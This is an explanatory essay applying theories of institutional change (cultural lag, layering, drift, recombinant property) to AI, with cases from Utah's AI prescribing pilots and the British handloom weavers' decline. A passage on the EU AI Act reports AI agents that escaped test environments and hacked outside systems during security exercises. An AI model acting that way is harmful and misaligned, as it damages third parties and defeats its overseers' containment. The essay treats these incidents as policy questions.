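# When old and new social orders coexist under transformative AI, and whether past knowledge still applies

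## What does it mean for an old and a new social order to coexist?

When a society changes deeply, much of the old order stays in place for a long time. Courts still apply rules from an earlier economy, families keep customs that suited another way of earning a living, and new arrangements develop around both. Social scientists have studied such periods for about a century. Their work has a new use now that AI is entering professions, markets and governments whose rules were designed for work done by humans.

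A patient in Utah shows the situation on a small scale. In January 2026 the state and a company, Doctronic, agreed to let the company's software renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The original prescription still had to come from a licensed clinician, under licensing law that took no account of AI. The renewal rested on something newer, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), a 12-month contract that the state's professional licensing division also joined. The office may adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but only together with the agency that regulates the field. So the old law stayed in force and the agreement sat on top of it. (Political scientists call this layering: adding new rules without removing the old ones.)

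The older authority, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), objected in a letter to the AI office on 20 April, noting how late it had learned of the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. In May the AI office was still working out, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether the software should need access to the health record kept by a patient's in-person provider. To get a box of pills, the patient depended on a licensed clinician, the software, the medical board and an office that the legislature had created only in 2024.

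A social order is the set of institutions, norms and economic arrangements that determine who may do what, who gets what and who decides. An institution is a lasting rule or practice that people expect others to follow. It can be formal, like medical licensing, or informal, like the habit of taking a doctor's advice. An overlap period is a time when arrangements from an older order and a newer one both govern people's lives.

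Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do nearly all the economically valuable work that people do. Because the first term describes AI's effects and the second its abilities, a country might have AGI for years before its institutions changed much, or be transformed by AI that never mastered some human jobs.

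As of December 2026, AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of those companies' research and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, but humans still hold practically every licence, public office and vote.

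### Cultural lag, non-simultaneity and intercurrence

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the best-known account of mismatch between old and new. He distinguished material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from adaptive culture (the laws, customs and organisations through which people adjust to material conditions). In modern societies, he argued, material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, the cultural lag, during which the two fit badly. He did not offer this as a universal law, since a society could in principle adapt its rules before the machines arrived, though that would take an unusual degree of prediction and planning.

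His main test was the law on workplace accidents. Before machine industry such accidents were few, and the common law of negligence dealt with them tolerably well by making whoever was at fault pay. Factories and railways multiplied the injuries, while employers acquired three defences in court. They owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the injury, or if a fellow worker had caused it. In *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, the legal historian John Fabian Witt describes how reformers turned against this "unholy trinity" of defences in the first decade of the twentieth century. The replacement was workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of who was at fault. New York passed the first modern American law of this kind in 1910, and by the end of the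 decade 39 states had followed.

To measure the lag, Ogburn had to decide when the country began to need compensation laws. Nobody had counted accidents in the early factories, so he estimated them. In 1870 about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. He applied the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand a year, which gave 3,500 deaths. Using the ratios of injuries to deaths from his own day, he then estimated about 100,000 disabilities of four weeks or longer and 350,000 shorter ones. He thought that even at half those rates, 1870 was hardly too early for compensation. He dated the start of the need to between 1850 and 1870 and the adjustment to around 1915, a lag of about half a century.

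The later date rests on statutes that anyone can look up, while the earlier one depends on Ogburn's view of how many dead and injured workers are enough to call for a law. The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that talk of lag disguises such judgements as statements about a sequence in time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* traces the idea's popularity from the 1920s through the 1950s, and many intellectuals kept using it after critics had attacked its subjectivity.

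Ogburn's own dates raise another difficulty. He traced the employers' new defences to an English case of 1837 and an American one of 1841, so the law that a worker met in 1870 was only partly a relic. Judges had reshaped it in the employers' favour during industrialisation. The law also underwent some of what political scientists call drift, where a rule stays the same on paper but changing circumstances alter what it does. Ogburn did see that interests were involved. He wrote that laws were delayed partly because a whole society had to pass them when only one class within it needed them. If so, the half-century of delay was partly a conflict that workers were losing, which the word "lag" understates.

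Ogburn's account places society on a single timeline, with some parts lagging behind. The German Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch (1977) rejected the single timeline in *Nonsynchronism and the Obligation to Its Dialectics*, a 1932 essay about Hitler's appeal. It begins, "Not all people exist in the same Now." Non-simultaneity (the essay's translator prefers "nonsynchronism") is the condition in which groups live by different times at the same date. Bloch's peasant owns the farm, uses machinery only as an aid within its old framework, and may well have a radio. Yet the village carpenter still makes wedding chests in a gothic form because earlier carpenters did, and puts a modern date on them. The impoverished office worker in the city wants prewar conditions back and finds in National Socialism a promise to restore them.

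Bloch calls some nostalgia false nonsynchronism. People who have lost money and want it back belong to the present, even if their slogans are old. Genuine nonsynchronism requires something old that has really survived, such as the peasant's farm or the power of the Prussian landed nobility. Bloch also distinguishes a subjective side, pent-up anger at the present, from an objective side, the remnants and unfinished business of the past. Economic crisis brings the two together, as angry people draw on what remains of the past. Bloch called Germany "the classical land of nonsynchronism" because it had no middle-class revolution until 1918 and so kept many of these remnants.

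The essay is a political argument without surveys or counts, and Bloch's Marxism leads him to assume from the start that industrial workers represent the present and peasants the past. He also expected workers disappointed by Hitler's government to join the Left, which had no chance of happening after the regime crushed the left-wing parties in 1933. Still, the essay contributes the idea, mostly missing from Ogburn's account, that people who live by an older arrangement may fight for it and that a crisis can make them stronger.

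Ogburn and Bloch both treat overlap as a departure from a normal state, which for Ogburn is a society whose parts fit together and for Bloch is a modern present that Germany had not fully reached. The American political scientists Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek deny that such a state exists. They use the term intercurrence to mean that several governing arrangements of different ages always operate together, each with its own rules and officials, and often in conflict.

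*Belated Feudalism* (Orren 1992) argues that a remnant of feudalism, the law of master and servant, remained part of the American constitutional system until well into the twentieth century, although the United States is usually described as liberal from its founding. That law gave way only when the labour movement, and then the collective bargaining of the 1930s, brought the workplace under laws made by legislatures. A steelworker in 1890 could vote as a citizen but was legally a servant at work. The rule about fellow workers' negligence grew out of the same relation of master and servant. Ogburn saw it as a case of late adjustment. Under the concept of intercurrence, it is a case of two orders being in force at once, with no guarantee that either would give way.

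If Orren and Skowronek are right, nobody should expect AI to move a society from one settled order to another with a gap in between. But if every period is an overlap, the term doesn't distinguish the 1870s or the 2020s from any other time. It is probably best to treat overlap as a matter of degree, which is greater the more often people encounter arrangements of different ages that conflict on things that matter. By that measure, Utah's dispute over prescription renewals is a minor case, and American labour law around 1900 was a severe one.

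### Many AI transitions

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, who research risks from AI, argued in 2023 that "the AI transition", which people writing about AI often treat as if it had a single date, should be broken up by domain. They divide each domain into periods according to who does the work best. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which is at most a bit helpful. In the "cyborg" period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI far outperforms people, and adding a person either doesn't help or makes the results worse.

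Each domain can thus go through two transitions, at its own dates. Some may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the middle stage or pass through it quickly. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that there will be many AI transitions rather than one, and that their order matters. If automation reaches persuasion and the making of culture early, for instance, a new ideology might push governments to nationalise the AI laboratories. If it reaches coordination between people first, they might use modest AI systems to bargain over limits on stronger ones. The two researchers expect the middle stages to be decisive even where they are short, because people then have more power than before and can still change course. (Another hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them influence.)

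Chess has been through all three periods. Strong players once beat every program, then for a while a player with a program could beat either alone, and now the person adds practically nothing. Some readers of the scheme disputed this last step, arguing that a human partner can always play the program's move, so the team can never be worse than the program. Kulveit answered that this holds only in an idealised case. If the person's advice is worse 99.9% of the time, the team gains only when it can pick out the remaining 0.1%. He proposed a more practical test, which asks how to divide a fixed budget for a task, say $1,000, between human labour and AI to get the best result. In chess, the money is best spent on more computing power. The test also replaces a sharp boundary with a ratio that researchers could track over time, which suits messier domains better.

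Programming was in the middle stage when Kulveit and Hadshar wrote, and it probably still is in December 2026, though much closer to the end of that stage. Models produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still choose what to build, direct the agents and decide what to accept, and so far this work seems to be worth paying for.

Kulveit and Hadshar sort domains by ability, which leaves a gap, because a social order is largely about permission. The law may require a human signature long after the signature has stopped improving anything, and an employer may hand a task to AI before AI does it well. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a second Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact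 up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. This schedule sets out what the state requires. It resembles a cyborg period turning into an AI period, but it gives no evidence on whether a physician and the software together prescribe better than either alone.

### Speed, depth and evenness

People arguing about whether change is "sudden" or "gradual" tend to conflate three properties. Speed is how quickly a change happens from start to finish. Depth is how much it alters who may do what, who gets what and who decides. Evenness is how closely different domains keep pace with each other.

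Workers' compensation spread through most American states in about ten years, which is fast for legislation, but it changed only one part of the relation between employer and worker. The industrialisation that made it necessary was a far deeper change and took generations. It was also so uneven that in 1922, by Ogburn's count, six states still had no such law in force, none of them very industrial. Machines took over chess almost completely, but this hardly affected the social order.

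Speed and evenness are the easiest to confuse. Suppose that ten domains each change completely in two years, but each starts three years after the one before. Anyone working in one domain lives through an upheaval, but the society as a whole takes 29 years to change, and for nearly all of that time some domains run on new arrangements and others on old ones. If all ten started together, the same changes would be over in two years, with hardly any overlap. Fast change can therefore produce a long overlap if it is uneven enough, and Kulveit and Hadshar's scheme gives some reason to expect unevenness from AI. The definition of transformative AI specifies only how deep the change is, not how fast or how evenly it arrives.

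That leaves three questions. How do societies behave while arrangements from two social orders are in force at once? How much of what people learned under the older order can they still trust? Is transformative AI likely to bring sudden change, and would sudden change be better than gradual change?

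## How do old institutions survive, change or fail beside new ones?

The House of Lords, a chamber of the British Parliament that began in the thirteenth century, has outlived the social order it came from, though it has changed a good deal. When trade unionists and socialists founded what became the Labour Party in 1900, they wanted to abolish the chamber, whose members mostly inherited their seats. Labour later had several chances to do so but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one brought in members with seats for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

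Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use this history to introduce a general account of how institutions change without breaking down. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about rich democracies, had argued that researchers tended either to understate how much was changing or to treat each change as a small adjustment that kept the existing system going. All three are political scientists or sociologists who study institutions historically, and their terms are now standard for describing what happens to old rules during an overlap period.

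### Displacement, layering, drift and conversion

Displacement means new rules replace old ones. It can happen quickly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as people gradually move from old institutions to new ones that compete with them. Mahoney and Thelen's example of slow displacement is the spread of markets in China and Cuba, which draw people away from older state-run arrangements.

Layering is common where challengers can't get rid of the old rules and can only add to them. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private ones. The conservatives hope the balance will shift towards the private schemes over time. An added layer can also damage the old institution. School vouchers, which let families spend public money at a school of their choice, leave neighbourhood schools formally untouched, but over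 the years they may weaken the local funding those schools depend on.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but changed circumstances alter its effect, and it continues only while nobody updates the rule. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by declining to move parliamentary seats there too. William Ogburn's term "cultural lag" would describe this as slowness, while "drift" draws attention to the people who gain from the delay and can often keep their gains by doing nothing.

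Conversion also leaves the text of a rule unchanged, but people actively put the rule to a new use. In 1982 a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux reforms, a set of labour laws meant to strengthen the country's weak unions by giving workers more of a voice in each plant. Employers used ambiguity in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, which ended up weaker than before. The political scientist Chris Howell traced the ambiguity to a compromise within the coalition behind the laws, which included a minority who wanted workers to manage firms themselves.

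Streeck and Thelen's list had a fifth entry, exhaustion, in which an institution withers because its ordinary operation uses up what it depends on. Mahoney and Thelen leave it out, although it seems to fit one of their own cases. The colonial government in Kenya introduced land titles for European settlers in the early 1900s and later extended them to Africans. After independence in 1963, the new government kept and reinforced the system. By 2004 it was in disrepute, although it ought to have grown stronger, since everyone who holds a title has a reason to defend the register. Con men had exploited people's trust in documents by selling them forgeries, and politicians had used similar methods, offering to protect people's property in return for political support.

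Kenya's land-title frauds went back to the 1970s, according to the political scientist Ato Kwamena Onoma, whose study Mahoney and Thelen rely on. Many Kenyans blamed the arrival of multiparty politics in 1991, but Onoma points out that the High Court had cancelled hundreds of titles before then. Mahoney and Thelen class the case as drift, because officials neglected to enforce the rules. Exhaustion seems to me the natural name for it, because the frauds worked only while people believed in titles, and each fraud weakened that belief. An institution can fail this way without any competitor.

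### Veto power and discretion

To explain when each of the four kinds of change happens, Mahoney and Thelen start from the premise that institutions distribute resources, so some people gain from them and others lose. On this view, an institution lasts only if those who benefit from it keep gathering support for it and win the arguments over what its rules mean.

Such arguments are always available because no rule covers every situation that will come up, and its drafters can't foresee most of them. Rules also rest on unwritten assumptions that can shift, and the people who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it. Mahoney and Thelen expect gradual change to start in this gap between a rule and its application.

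Two conditions are supposed to determine which kind of change occurs. One is whether defenders of the existing rules can easily veto change, because they are powerful or because the political system offers many points to block it. The other is how much discretion the institution leaves to those who interpret and enforce its rules. Mahoney and Thelen combine these conditions in a four-cell table adapted from the American political scientist Jacob Hacker.

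| | Enforcers have little discretion | Enforcers have much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can easily veto change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders can hardly veto change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong defenders can block a rule's repeal (displacement) and usually stop officials from openly giving it a new purpose (conversion), so both are unlikely. A veto is much less effective against additions that leave the old rule in place. It can't prevent drift, in which a changing environment alters the rule's effect, because preserving the old effect requires new action. Drift also requires enforcement loose enough for a gap to open between the rule and what people do. If the rule is too precise for that, challengers can only add to it.

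When a rule's defenders are weak, challengers can replace the rule if it is precise. If it is vague, they convert it by reinterpreting it, which is often easier than repealing it.

Mahoney and Thelen match each cell with a typical actor. "Insurrectionaries" seek displacement and openly try to bring an institution down. "Subversives" also want to replace it, but they follow its rules in the meantime and tend to work by layering. Parasitic "symbionts" need the institution to survive but exploit its wording against its purpose, as Kenya's con men did, which produces drift. "Opportunists" use whatever the rules allow and care little whether the institution lasts. They are the usual agents of conversion.

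Subversives and opportunists can both make a slow change look sudden. Under Brazil's authoritarian government, health activists built up municipal services inside the existing national system, and the results became visible only when the country returned to democracy. The political scientist Paul Pierson compared such subversives to termites in a basement. Opportunists usually do nothing, which helps defenders of the status quo, but they switch to supporting change once they think it is coming. The economist Timur Kuran found this in Eastern Europe in 1989, where citizens' declared preferences shifted dramatically as change became more likely to succeed. Dating these changes from when they became visible makes them seem sudden and leaves out the years in which they could have been noticed.

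### Layering in the US Congress

*Disjointed Pluralism* (2001), by the political scientist Eric Schickler, is the best-known demonstration of layering. It is a study of how members of the US Congress reorganised it in four periods between 1890 and 1989. Members want rules that help them win re-election, help their party, give them personal power and keep Congress strong against the president. A reform usually needed support from members with different motives, so it seldom followed a single design. Reformers also could not easily abolish committees whose chairs had built careers on them.

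The 1974 reform of the US congressional budget process added new institutions without removing the old ones. President Nixon was refusing to spend money that Congress had approved, and Congress had no procedure for deciding on total spending and total taxes together, since separate committees handled each. Congress could have merged those committees, but it instead created a budget committee in each chamber and a Congressional Budget Office to supply figures. The House reserved seats on its new committee for members of the old ones. From then on, Congress had an annual budget resolution in addition to the older process, and three sets of committees had some authority over the same money.

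This fits the top left cell of the table well. The old committees had fixed powers and strong defenders, so reformers added new layers on top of them. The committees survived, and anyone who had learned how the appropriations committees worked could still use most of that knowledge. But nobody was responsible for making the layers fit together, which is what Schickler meant by "disjointed".

### Recombinant property in Hungary

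Congress layered rules within one organisation. Hungarian managers faced a harder problem after the fall of communism, because they didn't know which social order their firms would have to survive in. *Recombinant Property in East European Capitalism* (1996), by the American sociologist David Stark, draws on eleven months in Budapest in 1993 and 1994. Stark did fieldwork in six firms, three of them among the country's twenty largest. He also compiled ownership data on the 200 largest corporations and 25 leading banks, and interviewed senior people in banks, ministries and political parties.

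Policy advisers disagreed about how to create private property in Hungary. Some wanted to transfer state enterprises to private owners as they stood. Others wanted to leave room for new firms to grow out of the small businesses that many Hungarians had run on the side under communism. Neither approach was going to plan. József Antall, the prime minister, had announced that the government would privatise more than half of state property by 1995, but about 3% of the state's productive capital had passed into private hands, according to a 1992 estimate. The number of registered private ventures had soared, but some had never earned anything, and many existed so that professionals could write off the rent and telephone bills for their flats.

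Stark found property that was neither state nor private. A large state enterprise would become a corporation, often still with the state as its main owner, and then spin off its workshops and departments as limited-liability companies. The parent firm held shares in these companies, and other large firms, managers and private investors might hold shares too. Stark called this recombinant property because people had made it by taking existing organisations apart and putting the pieces together differently.

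He interpreted it as hedging. A manager in 1993 could not assume that profit would decide which firms survived. Some unprofitable firms would stay open because officials judged them too important to close, and some profitable ones might not. Holding resources in more than one form made sense because the firm could then justify itself by market standards to one audience and by other standards to another.

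Managers could do this because the old order had never been as uniform as its official description. Under central planning, firms met their targets only through informal deals with other firms, and supervisors bargained with groups of workers whenever supplies ran short. These ties and habits outlasted Communist Party rule, and people used them to make credible promises while the formal rules were changing. Stark therefore rejected the idea of a "transition" from one order to another through an institutional vacuum. Like the theorists of intercurrence, he thought that societies always contain several orders, and that even fundamental change rearranges how they are interwoven.

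The public paid for some of this flexibility, because the government took over a growing share of firms' debts while the firms spread their assets across many small companies. It is also hard to hold a firm to one standard when it can answer to several. Recombinant property may also have been less durable than Stark's argument suggests. Hungary sold much of its large industry to foreign companies in the second half of the 1990s, so the arrangement may have been mainly a feature of the years of greatest uncertainty.

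Recombination doesn't fit neatly into any cell of Mahoney and Thelen's table, which classifies what happens to a rule. Stark asked what organisations do when they don't know which rules will count, and that question may be more useful to someone living through an overlap period.

### Does friction make large change more likely?

In Stark's account, leftovers from the old order steadied people while everything else was uncertain. In 2002, the American political scientist Robert Lieberman hypothesised nearly the opposite, that extraordinary political change becomes more likely as friction among coexisting political orders increases (quoted in Wolfe 2013, *Three Approaches to Ideas, Institutions, and Culture in Political Life*). Lieberman counted three kinds of order: governing institutions, the surrounding organisations such as parties and campaign groups, and the stock of ideas people use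 to argue about politics. Friction arises when these don't match. Individuals feel it when they can't go on as usual because the institutions available to them won't turn their ideas into policy.

Lieberman's evidence was American civil rights policy in the 1960s and 1970s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by employers, and most of its supporters defended it as a colour-blind law. It set up an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which opponents had kept very weak. Yet within a decade or so, the United States had one of the world's strongest systems of race-conscious affirmative action. Neither the weak agency nor the colour-blind ideas behind the law would, on their own, lead us to expect this. Lieberman argued that the mismatch between institutions and ideas drove the change. The commission's officials lacked the powers to do what the law seemed to promise,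 so they worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly.

Lieberman explains a puzzling case well, but the case is weak support for a general hypothesis because he chose a period in which a large change occurred. Testing the hypothesis also requires periods of high friction in which little changed, and American history includes a long one. The Constitution had guaranteed equal protection of the laws since 1868, but southern states enforced racial segregation for more than half of the following century. That mismatch between ideas and institutions was unusually stark, yet for decades it produced no national change on the scale of the 1960s.

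Two other objections concern how friction is supposed to cause change. Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek regard friction between orders as normal, and something that is always present can't explain why change comes at one time and not another. Rogers Smith, another political scientist, replied to Lieberman in 2006 that institutions and organisations are full of ideas, so it's a mistake to separate the three orders and look for clashes between them. In Smith's view, as Wolfe reports it, ideas bring about change only when particular groups and officials push for them. Friction may give people a motive for change, but they also need the means to act on it. That would account for the long quiet period under segregation, when the people with most to gain from change were largely shut out of southern politics.

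This is partly compatible with the view that old institutions stabilise a transition, because friction can make people want a change and older institutions can give them an orderly way to make it. Affirmative action, for example, was a large change, but it came through courts and a federal agency that kept working throughout.

There is also disagreement about whether living under two orders builds up pressure or relieves it. The Hungarian and American cases suggest that this depends on whether people can satisfy both orders at once. A Hungarian manager could hold shares in several kinds of company and wait to see which kind did best. A Black worker whom an employer turned away in 1966 had no such option, because the law entitled the worker to a remedy that the agency couldn't deliver. Two cases aren't enough to establish a pattern, but I expect hedging and some stability where people can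 comply with both sets of rules, and pressure for larger change where one set entitles people to something the other denies them.

### A prescribing pilot and a research exemption

Utah's acne pilot is close to pure layering. The state kept the law under which licensed clinicians prescribe and added an arrangement that lets Nolla Health's software issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, *Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026). Physicians' checks on these prescriptions loosen in stages until they review only a weekly sample.

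Both of Mahoney and Thelen's conditions seem to fit this case. Licensing law leaves little doubt about who may prescribe, and doctors could probably defeat an attempt to abolish licences, but they have much less power over additions. When most of Utah's medical board objected to the earlier agreement with Doctronic, it was already in force.

The layer's effect on the rule beneath it is harder to predict. Judging by the pensions example, the balance between the two is worth watching. If the list of treatments grows and other conditions follow, most routine prescribing could eventually pass through software while the licensing statute stays exactly as it was. Layering would then have led to drift, because "under a physician's supervision" means something quite different when the physician sees only a handful of cases a week.

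*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions had presented the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue a research exemption excludes such testing from the EU's AI Act.

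The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, leaves out research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The case for calling this drift is that the wording has stayed the same while the thing it covers has changed. An ordinary test in the early 2020s posed little danger to anyone outside the laboratory. An agent under test can now break into a stranger's computer, so an exemption meant to protect research may also protect conduct that harms third parties. (Breaking into computers remains illegal under other laws. The exemption affects whether the AI Act's regulators have a say.)

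But the Act still covers testing "in real world conditions". A company can argue that its test was a simulation that failed, and a regulator can answer that the conditions turned out to be real. The text allows both readings, and changing it would require the European Parliament and the member states to agree. Mahoney and Thelen associate this combination of high discretion and strong veto with drift.

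Drift also depends on nobody intervening, and the Commission may soon do so, so for now the exemption is only a possible case of drift. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. If the Commission reads the exemption narrowly and the courts agree, any drift will end. Whether that would be conversion or just enforcement of the rule as intended depends on what its drafters intended, which is part of the dispute.

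### Explanation and prediction

The political scientist Capoccia describes theories of gradual change from within as highly influential. They deserve that influence for giving us useful terms for describing change, but they have serious problems as a method of prediction. Some of these problems already appear in the two AI cases.

Observers often learn how strong a veto is by seeing whether anyone manages to use it. Utah signed an agreement without its medical board's consent, but someone who didn't know that might think the board was a powerful defender. Discretion is also hard to judge. Utah's AI office exists to adjust how existing rules apply to particular products. If that counts as discretion, the acne pilot moves to the right-hand side of the table, where Mahoney and Thelen would expect drift or conversion. I put it on the left partly because I already knew the outcome was layering.

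The answer also depends on what one counts as the institution. Schickler found layering in Congress. Adam Sheingate, in the same volume as Mahoney and Thelen's chapter, examined three episodes in which members of the House of Representatives changed the balance of power between the Speaker and minorities by finding new applications for old rules, which is conversion. Both accounts can be right, since some congressional rules are precise and others are vague. If so, the scheme applies to individual rules, and anyone who wants to know what will happen to "medicine" or "Congress" has to work out which rules matter most before using the table.

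Even a correct classification leaves out the timing and size of a change. Someone who knew that the House of Lords had strong defenders in 1900 might have expected additions rather than abolition, but could not have predicted from this that life members would come in 1958, or that the chamber would one day be known for defending civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen write that their arguments can be judged only by analyzing concrete cases, and they offer the scheme as a starting point for that work.

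Recording the classification before the outcome is known could make the scheme more predictive. If Utah's licensing rules combine strong defenders with little discretion, I would expect the state to keep adding exceptions for particular products and conditions, and not to repeal the licence requirement for whole classes of prescribing while most of the medical board still objects. If the EU exemption is drifting, I would expect its wording to stay the same over the next few years while more risky testing is done under it. Such a repeal in Utah, or an early ruling in Europe that brings such tests under the Act, would count against the scheme, or at least against my use of it.

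## What happened when industrial and pre-industrial orders overlapped?

Nobody yet knows how Utah's pilot or the EU's exemption will turn out, but historians have wages, prices and head counts for much of industrialisation. From the 1760s to the 1850s, Britain had factories alongside cottage workshops, and a growing market for wage labour alongside parish relief under a law of 1601. Some of the most quoted numbers from this period are still disputed, including several now used in arguments about AI.

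### Handloom weavers and the power loom

In 1780, about 37,000 people in Britain wove cotton cloth by hand, usually in their own cottages. A manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. By 1820 there were 240,000 of these weavers, although factories had been using power looms commercially for nearly two decades (Allen, 2017, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*).

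| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | 37,000 | none |
| 1792 | 0% | 95,000 | experimental only |
| 1806 | 0% | 184,000 | a few hundred |
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | 109,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 43,000 | 250,000 |
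| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

(The first two head counts are estimates, which Allen gets by dividing the amount of yarn woven by what one weaver could use in a year.)

Factory spinning caused the older trade of hand weaving to grow. In the 1780s, spinning factories began to produce huge amounts of cheap yarn, but no workable machine could weave it. Hand weaving became a bottleneck, the slow step that limited how much cloth could be made. In 1768 a weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average about a third more than the labourer, which was 93% above what the 1768 ratio would have given them.

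High pay also made it worthwhile to build a mediocre machine. Edmund Cartwright had spent about £30,000 on power looms from the 1780s without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a better design in 1802. It averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employ women, who earned less than handloom weavers. From 1803, another machine coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they reached the loom, which saved enough time for one weaver with an assistant to mind two looms.

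Allen calculates that a standard piece of printing cloth cost 300 pence to make by hand at the average prices of 1800 to 1817. A power loom used with the paste machine could match that cost at 33 picks a minute, just below the speed Horrocks had reached. If weavers had still been earning 70% of a labourer's wage, the handmade piece would have cost 245 pence, and the power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to match it. Engineers didn't reach that speed until shortly before 1822.

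Cheap hand weaving would probably have delayed the power loom by nearly twenty years. Allen also suggests that without the weavers' high pay, it might never have been invented. That seems too strong, since Cartwright was willing to lose a fortune on looms in the 1780s, before weavers' pay peaked. The close match between 33 and 35 picks also depends on factory costs that Allen partly projects backwards from 1818.

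Low wages helped keep linen weaving in Ulster manual after power looms had driven most British cotton weavers out of the trade by the 1840s. The same looms could weave linen with small changes, but a hand weaver in Ulster cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose in the 1850s and manufacturers began buying power looms. Wages were not the only obstacle, because some kinds of linen still needed further technical work before power looms could weave them.

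In Britain, handloom weavers' pay collapsed well before their numbers did. Weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Two years later, 227,000 people were still weaving by hand. Judged by its size, the trade would have looked fairly healthy more than a decade after earnings began to fall. By mid-century, the remaining weavers earned a quarter to a third of a building labourer's wage.

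### Did workers in general fall behind?

The weavers were only one trade, and average wages can rise while one trade is ruined. But Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that British workers as a whole gained little for two generations. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages (earnings adjusted for the cost of living) by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, is one of several recent works to cite this lag when discussing AI.

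Both percentages need correcting. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeats the output calculation and gets 39% rather than 46%. The 12% for wages comes from an index by the economic historian Charles Feinstein, but Allen's own analysis uses a revised cost-of-living index, which gives 18%. These corrections shrink the gap between output and wages from 34 percentage points to 21, which is still substantial.

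Nobody measured national income at the time, so Allen started from an estimate of British output in 1830 and extended it back to 1760 using an index of production. For wages, he took Feinstein's average for manual workers and raised it by a constant 14% to allow for salaried and self-employed people. He then subtracted wages and land rents from output and counted the remainder as profit, so any error in the other series ends up in the profit estimate.

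On these figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while the profit rate roughly doubled. Allen attributes this to new technology, which raised the demand for capital and therefore profits. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, around the middle of the century, wages began to keep up with output.

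The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes both the wage and output figures. He estimates that wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, while output per person rose by only 29% in the century to 1860, which would make workers the main winners. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, are closer to Clark on wages. Most wage series are based on daily rates and a guess at how many days people worked, so Humphries and Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year instead. They found that wages rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, nearly as much as output.

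Allen's best reply concerns Clark's output figures. Clark estimates a much higher national income for 1801 than earlier scholars did, partly because he thinks landowners hid rent from the tax collector. His evidence is rents on charity land, but these were for new lettings, where rents run ahead of the average during inflation. Estimates of national income made at the time were also close to the earlier scholars' lower figure. This is good reason to doubt Clark's finding that output grew slowly, but it doesn't settle how fast wages rose.

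Crafts accepts Allen's wage series but rejects the fall in labour's share because of the prices Allen used. A weaver spent wages on bread and rent, but the employer paid those wages by selling cloth, which was getting cheaper much faster than the weaver's cost of living. The same pay could therefore buy little more bread than before but be worth a lot more cloth. Labour's share is money wages divided by the price of everything the country produces, then divided by output per worker. Allen had no annual series for that price, so he used consumer prices.

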